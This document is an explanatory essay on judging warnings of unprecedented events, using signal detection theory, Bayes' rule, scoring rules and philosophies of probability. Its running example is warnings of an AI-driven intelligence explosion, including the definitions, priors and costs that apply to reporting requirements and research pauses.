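# Base rates for one-off transitions: how to judge a warning of an event that has never happened

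## How warnings are scored, and what a one-off event leaves out

A one-off transition is a change that has not happened before and that, if it comes at all, will probably come only once. Examples would be the loss of a large ice sheet under modern conditions and the collapse of a unique ecosystem. Governments, companies and the public have to decide how much weight to give warnings of such changes. For ordinary warnings, such as storm forecasts or medical tests, they can check how often the warning has been right or wrong, and they can look up the event's base rate, which is the share of comparable cases or periods in which it occurs. A one-off transition has no base rate, and people who disagree about such warnings often disagree about what to use instead.

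A current case is the intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, though other definitions exist. In September 2026 Chan, Winter and colleagues judged that automating AI research had not yet raised productivity enough to trigger one, but that newer systems were probably getting close. On November 5 the research group METR reported that AI development at the company Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's report was the most influential new evidence behind a wave of public alarm,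 but Anthropic had redacted the most important data and sceptics remained unconvinced.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The standard tool for scoring warnings is signal detection theory, which grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar and later spread to radiology, weather forecasting and baggage screening. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, proposed that intelligence agencies use it to keep score of their analysts' predictions. The theory assumes that an event, such as a dictator's fall next month, either will happen or won't, and that the analyst either raises an alarm or doesn't.

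| | Event is real | Event is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the probability of an alarm when the event is real, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when it is not. Measuring the hit rate therefore requires real events, and measuring the false-alarm rate requires cases without one. McClelland notes that the scheme works equally well for detecting something already present and for forecasting something to come, provided that somebody eventually learns whether there was an event.

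An alarm is either on or off, but the evidence behind it usually comes in degrees. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who thinks a person may be approaching, based on a sound like footsteps, a faint outline and perhaps a trace of perfume. Together these cues amount to some strength of evidence, and the criterion is the strength at which the observer decides to say "yes". Lowering the criterion catches more real events but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

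McClelland illustrates the shift with two incidents from the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired missiles into the USS Stark, whose crew had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile, and 37 sailors died. Fourteen months later the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 civilians aboard. McClelland thinks the Stark miss probably pushed commanders in the area to err on the side of false alarms. Two incidents cannot establish that, but the mechanism is plausible, and it could operate even if commanders' ability to tell an airliner from a fighter stayed the same.

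A separate quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a detector tells the two states apart. It is the distance, in standard deviations of the noise, between the average strength of evidence when the event is real and the average when it is not. Landy gives the example of an observer who scores 47 hits on 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms on 60 trials without one, for a d′ of about 1.17. A more cautious observer with equally good eyes would have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but the same d′. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns collected published values that include 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.5 for rain in Chicago and 2.0 for the PSA test for prostate cancer. They add that values of 3 or more are rare.

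A high hit rate alone is not evidence of skill, since a forecaster who warns of disaster every week will never miss one. Mother Jones describes people who were worried about AI a few years ago and are now openly frightened. Stronger evidence could explain that change, but so could a lower threshold for alarm applied to much the same evidence. We can't tell which it was from the tone of the warnings.

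### What an alarm is worth

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. In McClelland's example, a company believes that about 2% of its employees use drugs and screens them with a test that has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. This corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3, well above that of most real diagnostic tests. Sara, an employee picked at random, tests positive. Among 1,000 employees, the test catches 19 of the roughly 20 who use drugs and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 who don't. Only 19 of the 68 positives are real, so the probability that Sara uses drugs is 28%.

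The same result comes out of a short formula, the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the event is real divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. For an alarm, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 95/5 = 19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 19 to 49, which is a probability of 19/68, or 28% again.

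The formula is useful because it keeps the quality of the evidence apart from everything an observer believed beforehand. The probability that someone gives to the event before counting the evidence is the prior. In the drug test the base rate supplies it. The effect of changing only the prior, with the test and Sara's result exactly as before, is large:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
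|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | 19 to 499 | about 4% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 19 to 49 | 28% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | about 68% |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the test, yet one could think Sara's result was almost certainly a mistake and the other that it was probably correct. Some of the dispute over AI warnings may well arise the same way, with people reading the same report with very different prior beliefs.

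Further evidence can close the gap, but only if it is independent. A second positive result whose errors were unrelated to those of the first would multiply the odds by 19 again, raising the probability to 88% for the person who started at 2% and to 42% for the person who started at 0.2%. Several commentators alarmed by the same METR report do not count as independent evidence, because if the report is wrong, they are all wrong.

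### When the evidence is strong enough

A posterior probability does not yet settle whether to raise the alarm, because that depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose that, with all the evidence counted, the event has probability P. Raising the alarm then carries an expected cost of (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm), and keeping quiet carries an expected cost of P × (cost of a miss). The alarm is the cheaper choice when the odds P/(1 − P) exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Replacing the posterior odds with prior odds times likelihood ratio, and writing p for the prior, gives the expected-cost criterion. Raise the alarm when

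likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The prior p affects the alarm threshold only through the factor (1 − p)/p, but that factor can outweigh everything else. It is 9 for a prior of 10%, 49 for 2% and 499 for 0.2%. If the two errors are equally bad, the drug test's likelihood ratio of 19 justifies an alarm only at the 10% prior. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds fall to 0.09, 0.49 and about 5, and a positive test clears all three. A likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence at all, so a threshold below 1, such as the one for the 2% prior, means precaution is worthwhile before any alarm has sounded.

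A low prior hurts weak detectors most. Scurich and colleagues list a d′ of 1.0 for tornado forecasts. For a detector with that d′, a 2% prior and bell-shaped noise, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, Landy's formula puts the best criterion about 4.4 standard deviations above the average noise. The detector would then catch roughly one real event in 2,900, so in practice the best policy is to ignore it. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion drops to half a standard deviation, and the same detector catches 69% of real events while raising a false alarm in 31% of the other cases. Landy describes baggage screeners and radiologists as facing this conflict, because their targets are rare, which favors caution about saying "yes", but missing one is serious. He cites evidence that people are bad at finding the right criterion when the prior is far from 50:50.

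In Landy's derivation, each cost is a difference between two outcomes. The cost of a miss is the value of raising the alarm when the event is real, minus the value of staying silent. If nobody could do anything useful with the warning, that difference is zero, however terrible the event. Scurich and colleagues, who use the same criterion to decide which air passengers should get lighter screening, stress that the acceptable tradeoff between errors is a value judgement that statistics cannot supply. It is also easy to invert the odds by mistake. In their illustration, wrongly giving a passenger lighter screening is three times as bad as wrongly withholding it, and they say the cost ratio and the odds cancel when 25% of passengers are low-risk. By their equation, the two cancel at 75%, and the threshold at 25% is 9.

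### What a one-off transition removes

Scurich and colleagues would calibrate a detector by first drawing a sample of known positive cases and a sample of known negative cases. They expect the necessary records to be hard to find even in aviation security. An intelligence explosion has never happened, so there are no positive cases to sample.

An unprecedented change has no clear base rate. McClelland defines the base rate as the probability that the event occurs in the population of events under examination, and it is unclear what that population would be, because counting years, technologies, or past economic transformations would give different answers. The prior therefore has to come from something other than a count of the event itself, and the table above shows how much depends on the prior.

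The hit rate is also missing, because there has never been a real case for an alarm to detect or miss. Without it, nobody can calculate d′ or an alarm's likelihood ratio from experience. But because a hit rate cannot exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. An alarm that sounds in 5% of quiet periods can therefore multiply the odds by at most 20, however sensitive it is claimed to be.

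Landy defines expected gain as the average an observer would get if the same situation were repeated many times. The company in McClelland's example can accept wrongly flagging 49 employees because it can follow up every positive and its policy will be beneficial on average. Someone who acts on a warning of an intelligence explosion acts only once, so later cases cannot offset a false alarm or a miss. (Whether a probability for such a single case means anything is disputed.) Repetition also lets forecasters correct their mistakes. McClelland cites Dutch weather forecasters who learned after a year of issuing probabilities that they had been overforecasting, and whose accuracy had improved markedly by the end of the second year. Forecasters of a one-off transition cannot correct themselves this way before the event.

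### What remains

We can still count false alarms because quiet periods are plentiful. Landy's observer correctly stayed silent on 39 of 60 trials without a signal, which is enough to place the criterion at 0.385 standard deviations above the average noise without using the signal trials. With no positive cases, we can therefore measure how readily a detector raises an alarm, but not how accurate it is.

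Counting hits and false alarms is hard because someone has to decide which periods were quiet. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, at first doubled roughly every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. A rule that issued a warning whenever the pace of this measure doubled would already have done so, at a time when they judged that no explosion had been triggered. Whether that warning was a false alarm or an early hit depends on how far ahead the rule was meant to predict.

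The costs can also still be estimated, and they depend on the response as much as on the event. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider measures that include standardized reporting by AI companies and options to pause specific research workloads. Needless reporting would cost far less than a needless pause, so for an equal benefit, reporting should have its own, much lower threshold.

A likelihood ratio can be calculated for an event that has never happened, as long as two hypotheses are precise enough to give the probability of the evidence under each. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a pair for AI progress. In its model, improvements to AI software arrive at random moments. Under steady progress the average wait between improvements stays constant, and under acceleration each improvement raises the arrival rate by a fixed proportion.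 With the paper's illustrative values, and improvements that each double software quality, the rate rises by about 31% each time, so during the fifth wait it is nearly three times the starting rate. If the fifth wait lasts as long as the starting average, the paper's formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, which counts against acceleration. If it lasts a tenth as long, the ratio is about 2.4 in favor of acceleration. Multiplying the ratios from successive waits gives the likelihood ratio for the whole record.

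Both error rates of this test are calculated from the assumed model, without historical data, so they are only as good as the model. Li and colleagues say that their numbers are not empirical forecasts. Their ideal observer sees every improvement and when it occurs, whereas actual observers see model releases, experiments and incomplete records.

METR's finding can be assessed the same way, though with much rougher numbers. One would expect a doubled pace of development early in an intelligence explosion, but also if AI tools had given researchers a large gain that diminishing returns will soon reduce. Chan and colleagues accept that progress could fade in this way even after full automation. If the doubling is about equally probable on both accounts, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the report should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability that an explosion has begun. A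 reader who thinks a temporary gain of that size is unlikely will put the ratio higher. Outsiders have little basis for estimating either probability because the most important evidence is redacted.

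## Defining the event so that an alarm can be right or wrong

METR's report of a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic alarmed some readers and left others unmoved, but nobody could yet say whether it was a hit or a false alarm. The result of McClelland's drug test can be judged that way because Sara either uses drugs or doesn't, but an intelligence explosion has no such clear boundary. Before anyone can assign it a prior, they have to choose a threshold that separates an explosion from merely fast progress, a warning window (the period the alarm covers), and a rule for deciding whether progress crossed the threshold in that period.

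Public statements about AI often come without any of these. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk has said much the same. Yet it also reports that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical. Without an agreed test, neither Altman nor Naam would have to concede, whatever happens next.

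### Definitions in use

Chan and colleagues' definition, years of advances compressed into months or less, covers a very wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months is about 2.2 times the normal pace, and ten years in two months is 60 times. They acknowledge in a note that making the definition precise is tricky and leave that to future work. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also leaves the speed open, and a footnote describes the exact speed required as "ultimately fairly arbitrary".

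An arbitrary choice can still matter a great deal. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a growth model to estimate how much progress an explosion based on software alone would compress, measured in years of progress at recent rates.

| Amount of progress | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
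| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

All four numbers come from the same model, yet the highest is six times the lowest. Two people who put the probability of "an intelligence explosion" at 60% and 10% may disagree only about what the phrase means.

Sometimes the phrase refers to a different kind of event. The central claim of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of progress in technology as a whole within a decade. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI could therefore pass any threshold in the table without technology advancing a century in a decade, and someone who warned of one event shouldn't get credit if only the other happens.

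Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. The company concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

Outsiders can't score such a claim until "dramatic" has a number. One natural choice would be a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI. An observer with good data could see a doubling soon after it began, but would have to wait however many months the rule specified before calling it sustained. To attribute it to AI, they would also need to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

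Attribution has already decided one case. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had improved faster than the previous trend, but attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It also said that early claims of large AI-attributable gains had not held up. Anyone who had scored an alarm based on those claims would have had to change the score.

METR's later finding comes much closer to meeting a doubling test, because METR attributed most of the extra speed to AI models. Whether it meets the test depends on how long the speed lasts and on whether scores on well-specified tests are the right measure. A developer working at exactly twice the normal pace makes two years of progress in twelve months, which is a borderline case of "years into months". The same measurement could confirm one alarm but leave another undecided.

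### Growth that nobody could observe to the end

A more mathematical definition uses the shape of the growth curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes two shapes that modellers often treat as one. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate eventually rises above any fixed level. Growth towards a vertical asymptote is more extreme, because the quantity would pass every finite level before a particular date. In Ord's example of the first shape, a capability measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never approach a vertical asymptote.

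After twelve months of that pattern, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level, compared with about three times at a steady 10% a month. Steady growth would take five years to reach the same level. Given this history, a warning of five years' progress in one year would be right, but a warning of an asymptote would be wrong.

Ord also expects something to stop the real process before it reaches an asymptote, such as a limit on hardware or data, or a minimum time for each round of improvement, so nobody would ever observe one. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, local measurements can "neither rule out nor confirm" that an explosion is under way. Anyone judging whether an alarm about an asymptote was right would have to rely on a model.

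Faster-than-exponential growth is easier to look for, but whether we find it can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same improvement is exponential. He is also wary of METR's time horizon, which could in theory become infinite merely because a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark. A rule for settling the question therefore has to specify the measure in advance.

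An observer could not settle any of these definitions on the day the event began. The earliest dates differ:

| Event | When an observer could settle it |
|---|---|
| Years of AI progress in months (Chan and colleagues) | At the end of those months |
| Doubled pace, sustained and attributable to AI | After the agreed period, plus the time needed to rule out other causes |
| Faster-than-exponential growth (Ord) | After several readings, and only on the chosen scale |
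| Growth towards a vertical asymptote (Ord) | Never from observation alone |

### Who settles it

The best data on the pace of research inside an AI company belong to the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew partly on a non-public document that included results from Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. An outside review is better than the company assessing itself, but other outsiders still can't check the result. Chan and colleagues propose standardized reporting to third-party auditors as well as governments. The reports could cover the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. If companies began reporting before anyone raised an alarm, the early figures would provide a baseline that nobody could adjust afterwards.

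A warning that someone could later judge right or wrong might read: "Before the end of 2028, at least one AI developer will make three years of progress, at the average rate of 2022 to 2025, within twelve months. An independent auditor with access to the developers' records will decide by the middle of 2029." Every number in it is debatable. The auditor would also need a named measure of progress, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI. But changing any of these terms defines a different event, which needs its own prior.

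### How long the window is

The window affects the prior directly. Suppose that the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that the event happens given that it hasn't happened yet, is a constant 2% a year. This is equivalent to about 0.17% a month and 18% a decade. Now apply the likelihood ratio of 19 from the drug test:

| Warning window | Prior | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 19 |
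|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.17% | 3% |
| One year | 2% | 28% |
| Ten years | 18% | 81% |

Claiming that an alarm refers to a longer period makes it more credible if the likelihood ratio is held fixed. But the ratio would not stay at 19, because it came from a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and for a monitoring system each of those rates applies to a particular length of time.

Suppose the 5% is a monthly rate, so the system raises a false alarm in one quiet month out of twenty. If the months are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a quiet year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If an observer counts an alarm at any time during the year as a warning for that year, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.46, or about 2.2, even if the system never misses a real event. That gives a posterior of about 4% instead of 28%. Over a quiet decade, the probability of a false alarm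 is 99.8%, so an alarm at some point in those ten years would barely change the posterior, which would stay at 18%.

The same misreading of the data may set off the alarm month after month, in which case the yearly false-alarm rate will lie somewhere between 5% and 46%. If false alarms are independent from month to month, keeping the yearly rate at 5% requires a monthly rate of about 0.43%, roughly a twelfth of the original. Unless the detector improves, the only way to reach that rate is to raise the criterion, which means missing more real events.

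### Onsets without a date

These calculations assume that the event begins at a definite time, but Ord describes a plausible path on which the explosion has no definite start. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. AI then shortens each round of improvement, so growth accelerates until it settles at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually progress levels off.

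The choice of threshold can move the date of the event by many months. In Chan and colleagues' illustrative figures, the pace of progress doubles about nine and a half months after AI research is fully automated and reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 months, if nothing else slows it down. An alarm at month 12 would be late if the threshold were a doubling and about five months early if it were a tenfold increase.

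Observers disagree about whether a self-improvement loop has even begun. Some see researchers' current use of AI as its early stages, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The two groups could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every detail of how researchers work.

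One solution is to use two thresholds, counting any pace below a doubling as quiet and any pace above tenfold as an explosion, and to leave the time in between unscored. This avoids arguments about borderline months, but on the figures above it discards seven or eight months in which people would badly want to know whether to trust an alarm. Another solution is to wait until the pace reaches tenfold and then date the onset to the month when it first doubled. This gives a definite date, but only in retrospect.

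### Alarms that come early

An alarm that sounds only after the threshold has been crossed may be useless. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain, but fear that it may be too late to act once one begins. The rule therefore has to specify how early an alarm must come. An alarm might count as a hit if the event begins between six months and three years later, where six months is the shortest time in which anyone could respond.

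The upper limit matters because an alarm with no deadline can never be proved false. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow the first machine that far surpassed human intellect. He gave no date, so six decades without an explosion don't show that he was wrong.

Even if each alarm has an expiry date, a warner could renew it every time it lapses. If the hazard is a constant 2% a year, someone who issues a new one-year alarm every year will on average be wrong 49 times before being right once. This could still be a sensible precaution if a miss were more than 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, but people who hear the alarm learn nothing about that particular year.

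### Alarms that prevent the event

An alarm is hardest to score when it leads people to prevent the event. On their summary page, Chan and colleagues propose a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and the option to shut down high-stakes research experiments. If an alarm sounds, a government imposes the limit, and no explosion follows, a scorer who looks only at what happened will record a false alarm. If the limit is lower than the pace that defines an explosion, compliance makes the event impossible by definition and every earlier warning false.

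Correcting for prevented accidents by excluding the alarms that people acted on introduces a bias, because those alarms are more likely to be real. Imagine ten alarms at comparable nuclear reactors, five of them real. Operators act on the five that look strongest, four of which are real, and prevent all four accidents. Only one accident happens, so counting accidents suggests that one alarm in ten was real. Excluding the alarms that operators acted on raises this to one in five, still well below the true figure of one in two.

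The scorer wants to know whether the event would have happened without the response. Nobody can observe that, but a definition based on what AI systems can do comes closer to capturing it than one based on how fast progress actually goes. Chan and colleagues mention one such condition, self-sustaining acceleration, from a paper by Cunningham and colleagues. AI systems meet it when they can accelerate progress without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Anthropic uses a similar condition when it judges whether a model could substitute for its researchers. An auditor might be able to test either condition with limited experiments while a speed limit was in force.

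Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but the acceleration could fade before it compressed years of progress into months. An auditor who found such acceleration during a pause would have good reason to think the alarm was justified, but wouldn't know whether the pause had prevented an explosion.

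## Whether a single event can have a probability, and how one can be checked

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability to the event in the warning drafted above, in which an AI developer makes three years of progress within twelve months before the end of 2028. An auditor can eventually say whether that happened, but neither answer will prove the forecaster wrong, because an event with a probability of 5% usually doesn't happen and occasionally does. Some theorists conclude that a single event has no probability. Others think each person can have their own probability for it. A warning calculation needs a prior, so anyone who does the calculation takes a side in this dispute, knowingly or not.

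### What the number could mean

The mathematician Richard von Mises took the strictest view, defining probability only for what he called a kollektiv, an endless sequence of comparable observations. One example in his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* follows healthy 40-year-old men and records a 1 for each who reaches his 41st birthday and a 0 for each who dies first. As the record grows, the proportion of 1s settles near a fixed value, which is the probability. The probability belongs to the sequence, and to any one man only as a member of it. Von Mises refused to apply the theory to whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because that question is not one of a series of repeated observations. By the same standard, a transition that has never happened has no prior probability, so Bayes' rule cannot be applied to it.

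He also required the sequence to be irregular. If someone picks out observations by a rule based only on earlier results, the frequency among those picked must match the frequency in the whole sequence. This matters for the false-alarm rate, the one error rate we can count for a one-off event. Quiet months form a sequence, so a monthly false-alarm rate could be a probability in his sense. But if one misreading of the data can keep an alarm sounding for months, alarms will be more common in months that follow an alarm, and the sequence fails the test.

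Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, reports that philosophers have largely given up on frequency as an account of what probability means, although it remains popular among statisticians. He defends a version that defines probabilities as the long-run frequencies that almost all initial conditions of a physical system would produce. He accepts that this definition doesn't fit some everyday talk of probability and is content for another interpretation to cover it. The prior for a one-off transition would almost certainly fall outside his definition too.

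The economist Frank Knight distinguished objective probabilities from estimates by whether similar cases can be grouped. A champagne producer loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar decisions to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) called the manufacturer's figure an "estimate" and thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective probability. But he also held that uniqueness is a matter of degree, since nothing in experience is entirely unlike everything else, and that people have to act on estimates anyway. They judge separately how far to trust an estimate, and Knight thought their actions depended as much on that judgement as on the estimate itself. Someone who follows him would therefore report a prior of 5% together with their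 confidence in it, although the expected-cost criterion uses only the 5%.

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage took probability to be a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets the person would accept or, in Savage's more general version, the actions they would take. In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces with notes, de Finetti denied that probability exists independently of the people who hold beliefs. He required those beliefs to be coherent, but on his view repetition can't be what justifies using probability. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that he doubted "repeatable event" was a clear notion, because people know so little about the exact conditions of each trial.

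Coherence rules out sets of beliefs that would commit a person to a guaranteed loss. Someone who gives 10% to an explosion before the end of 2028 and 95% to no explosion in that time should be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens and 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.05 and pay a dollar, so the buyer loses five cents whatever happens. Giving 5% to an explosion by 2028 and 3% to one by 2035 is also incoherent, since any explosion by 2028 is also an explosion by 2035.

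These constraints don't determine a single probability. In the drug-test example, priors of 0.2% and 10% are both coherent. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes the statistician Philip Dawid and the philosopher Maria Carla Galavotti on the suspicion this creates, particularly among physicists and forensic scientists, that for a subjectivist "anything goes". Someone who has to justify an alarm to people with other priors can't accept that, though a person deciding alone could.

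Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, rejects the division between unique and repeatable events. Every event is unique, since even a coin toss cannot happen again at the same time and place, but every event also belongs to kinds. Someone who has known his friend Sam for years has a rough idea of how often Sam goes to the movies on a weeknight, and so has some basis for judging whether he will be home this evening. Kyburg's rule is to take the frequency from the smallest class that contains the event and has statistics. For Sara, who tested positive for drugs, that means using her department's figure instead of the company's, if there is one. If she belongs to two groups with different frequencies, and neither group contains the other, the simplest version of the rule gives no probability. Kyburg therefore allows ranges, which in the worst case run from 0 to 1.

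Bayes' rule can update a range of priors as well as a single one. If the drug test's priors of 0.2% and 10% are the ends of a range, the posterior runs from about 4% to 68%. A range from 0 to 1 stays the same whatever the evidence, because no finite likelihood ratio moves a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1.

| View | Prior for a transition that has never happened |
|---|---|
| Von Mises | None |
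| Knight | An estimate, with a separate judgement of how far to trust it |
| Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage | Any number that coheres with the person's other beliefs |
| Kyburg | The frequency in the smallest class with statistics, or a range that may be as wide as 0 to 1 |

### The case against using such numbers

Someone who accepts any of these views except von Mises's can still think that a particular forecast is worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They argue that published probabilities of human extinction from AI have no basis a sceptic would have to accept, and that governments shouldn't act on them. In their view, a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people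 can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would harm people who now benefit from those releases. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic, and the most familiar is to point to past cases. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin, and past accidents are a good enough guide for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose. Political events are harder to match with past cases. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still. They think the extinction of other species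 and the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a theory. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a burglar at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a jewel. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any whose impact they have observed, because they can work out from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory for AI. A sceptic who rejects the assumptions of existing models, such as Forethought's growth model of a software-driven explosion, has no reason to accept their results.

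The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in a months-long tournament in 2022, high estimates from AI experts and low ones from skilled forecasters differed at least a hundredfold, and they thought the participants' written reasons were much like anyone's speculation about superintelligence. Even a forecaster with a model would have to allow for the probability that the model is wrong, and the model can't be used to calculate that probability.

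People accept unexplained judgements from someone with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record can't justify extinction forecasts either. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should take the prediction seriously. Extinction forecasts are also impossible to score. Reciprocal scoring tries to get around this by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, and it performed as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth by trying harder, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to study, and on their having no easier way to guess what the others will say. Once a tournament has published its median, the next group can start from that.

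They also expect the errors to tend towards overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A similar bias among election forecasters would show up after a few elections.

### How many forecasts it takes to expose an overestimate

A thought experiment shows how lightly scoring rules can penalize an overestimate of a rare event. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1%, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their log scores are about −0.01 and −0.000001, and their Brier scores are 0.0001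 and almost exactly 0. The first forecaster scores almost as well as the second, even though 1% may be 10,000 times too high.

In the thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of very unlikely events is "simply empirically undetectable".

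With a floor of ε = 0.01, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4 on the log score and ε³/3 on the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with variances of about 0.25 for the log score and 0.04 for the Brier score. The number of questions needed is about 5.4 times the variance divided by the square of the advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor use a rough scaling argument that leaves out the constants. Including them raises the number of questions needed to about two billion for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score, which strengthens their conclusion.

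The result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. A tournament can put the same questions to both. They then give identical answers to the 99% of questions whose true probability is above 1%, and all the luck on those questions cancels out. On the same assumptions, and with a bell-curve approximation, the requirements become:

| G's lowest forecast | Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions |
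|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Log | about 2 billion | about 110,000 |
| 1% | Brier | about 2 trillion | about 80,000 |
| 5% | Log | about 3 million | about 4,300 |
| 5% | Brier | about 120 million | about 3,200 |

Most of those questions still don't help distinguish F from G, since the two disagree on only one in a hundred or one in twenty. Anyone who suspects a forecaster of exaggerating small risks can skip the overall score and look only at the forecasts of small risks. If someone gives 5% to each of 59 unrelated events and the forecasts are right, there is less than a 5% chance that none of the events happens. The same test takes 299 events for forecasts of 1%, about 30,000 for forecasts of one in 10,000, and about three million for forecasts of one in a million.

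A test can easily detect a forecaster's habit of giving several per cent to things that almost never happen. Smaller errors take more questions to find. If events forecast at 5% actually happen 2.5% of the time, it takes roughly 400 questions to have an 80% chance of noticing. The thought experiment is right about extremely small probabilities, because nobody could gather enough questions to show that a forecaster's one in a million was any better than one in 100,000.

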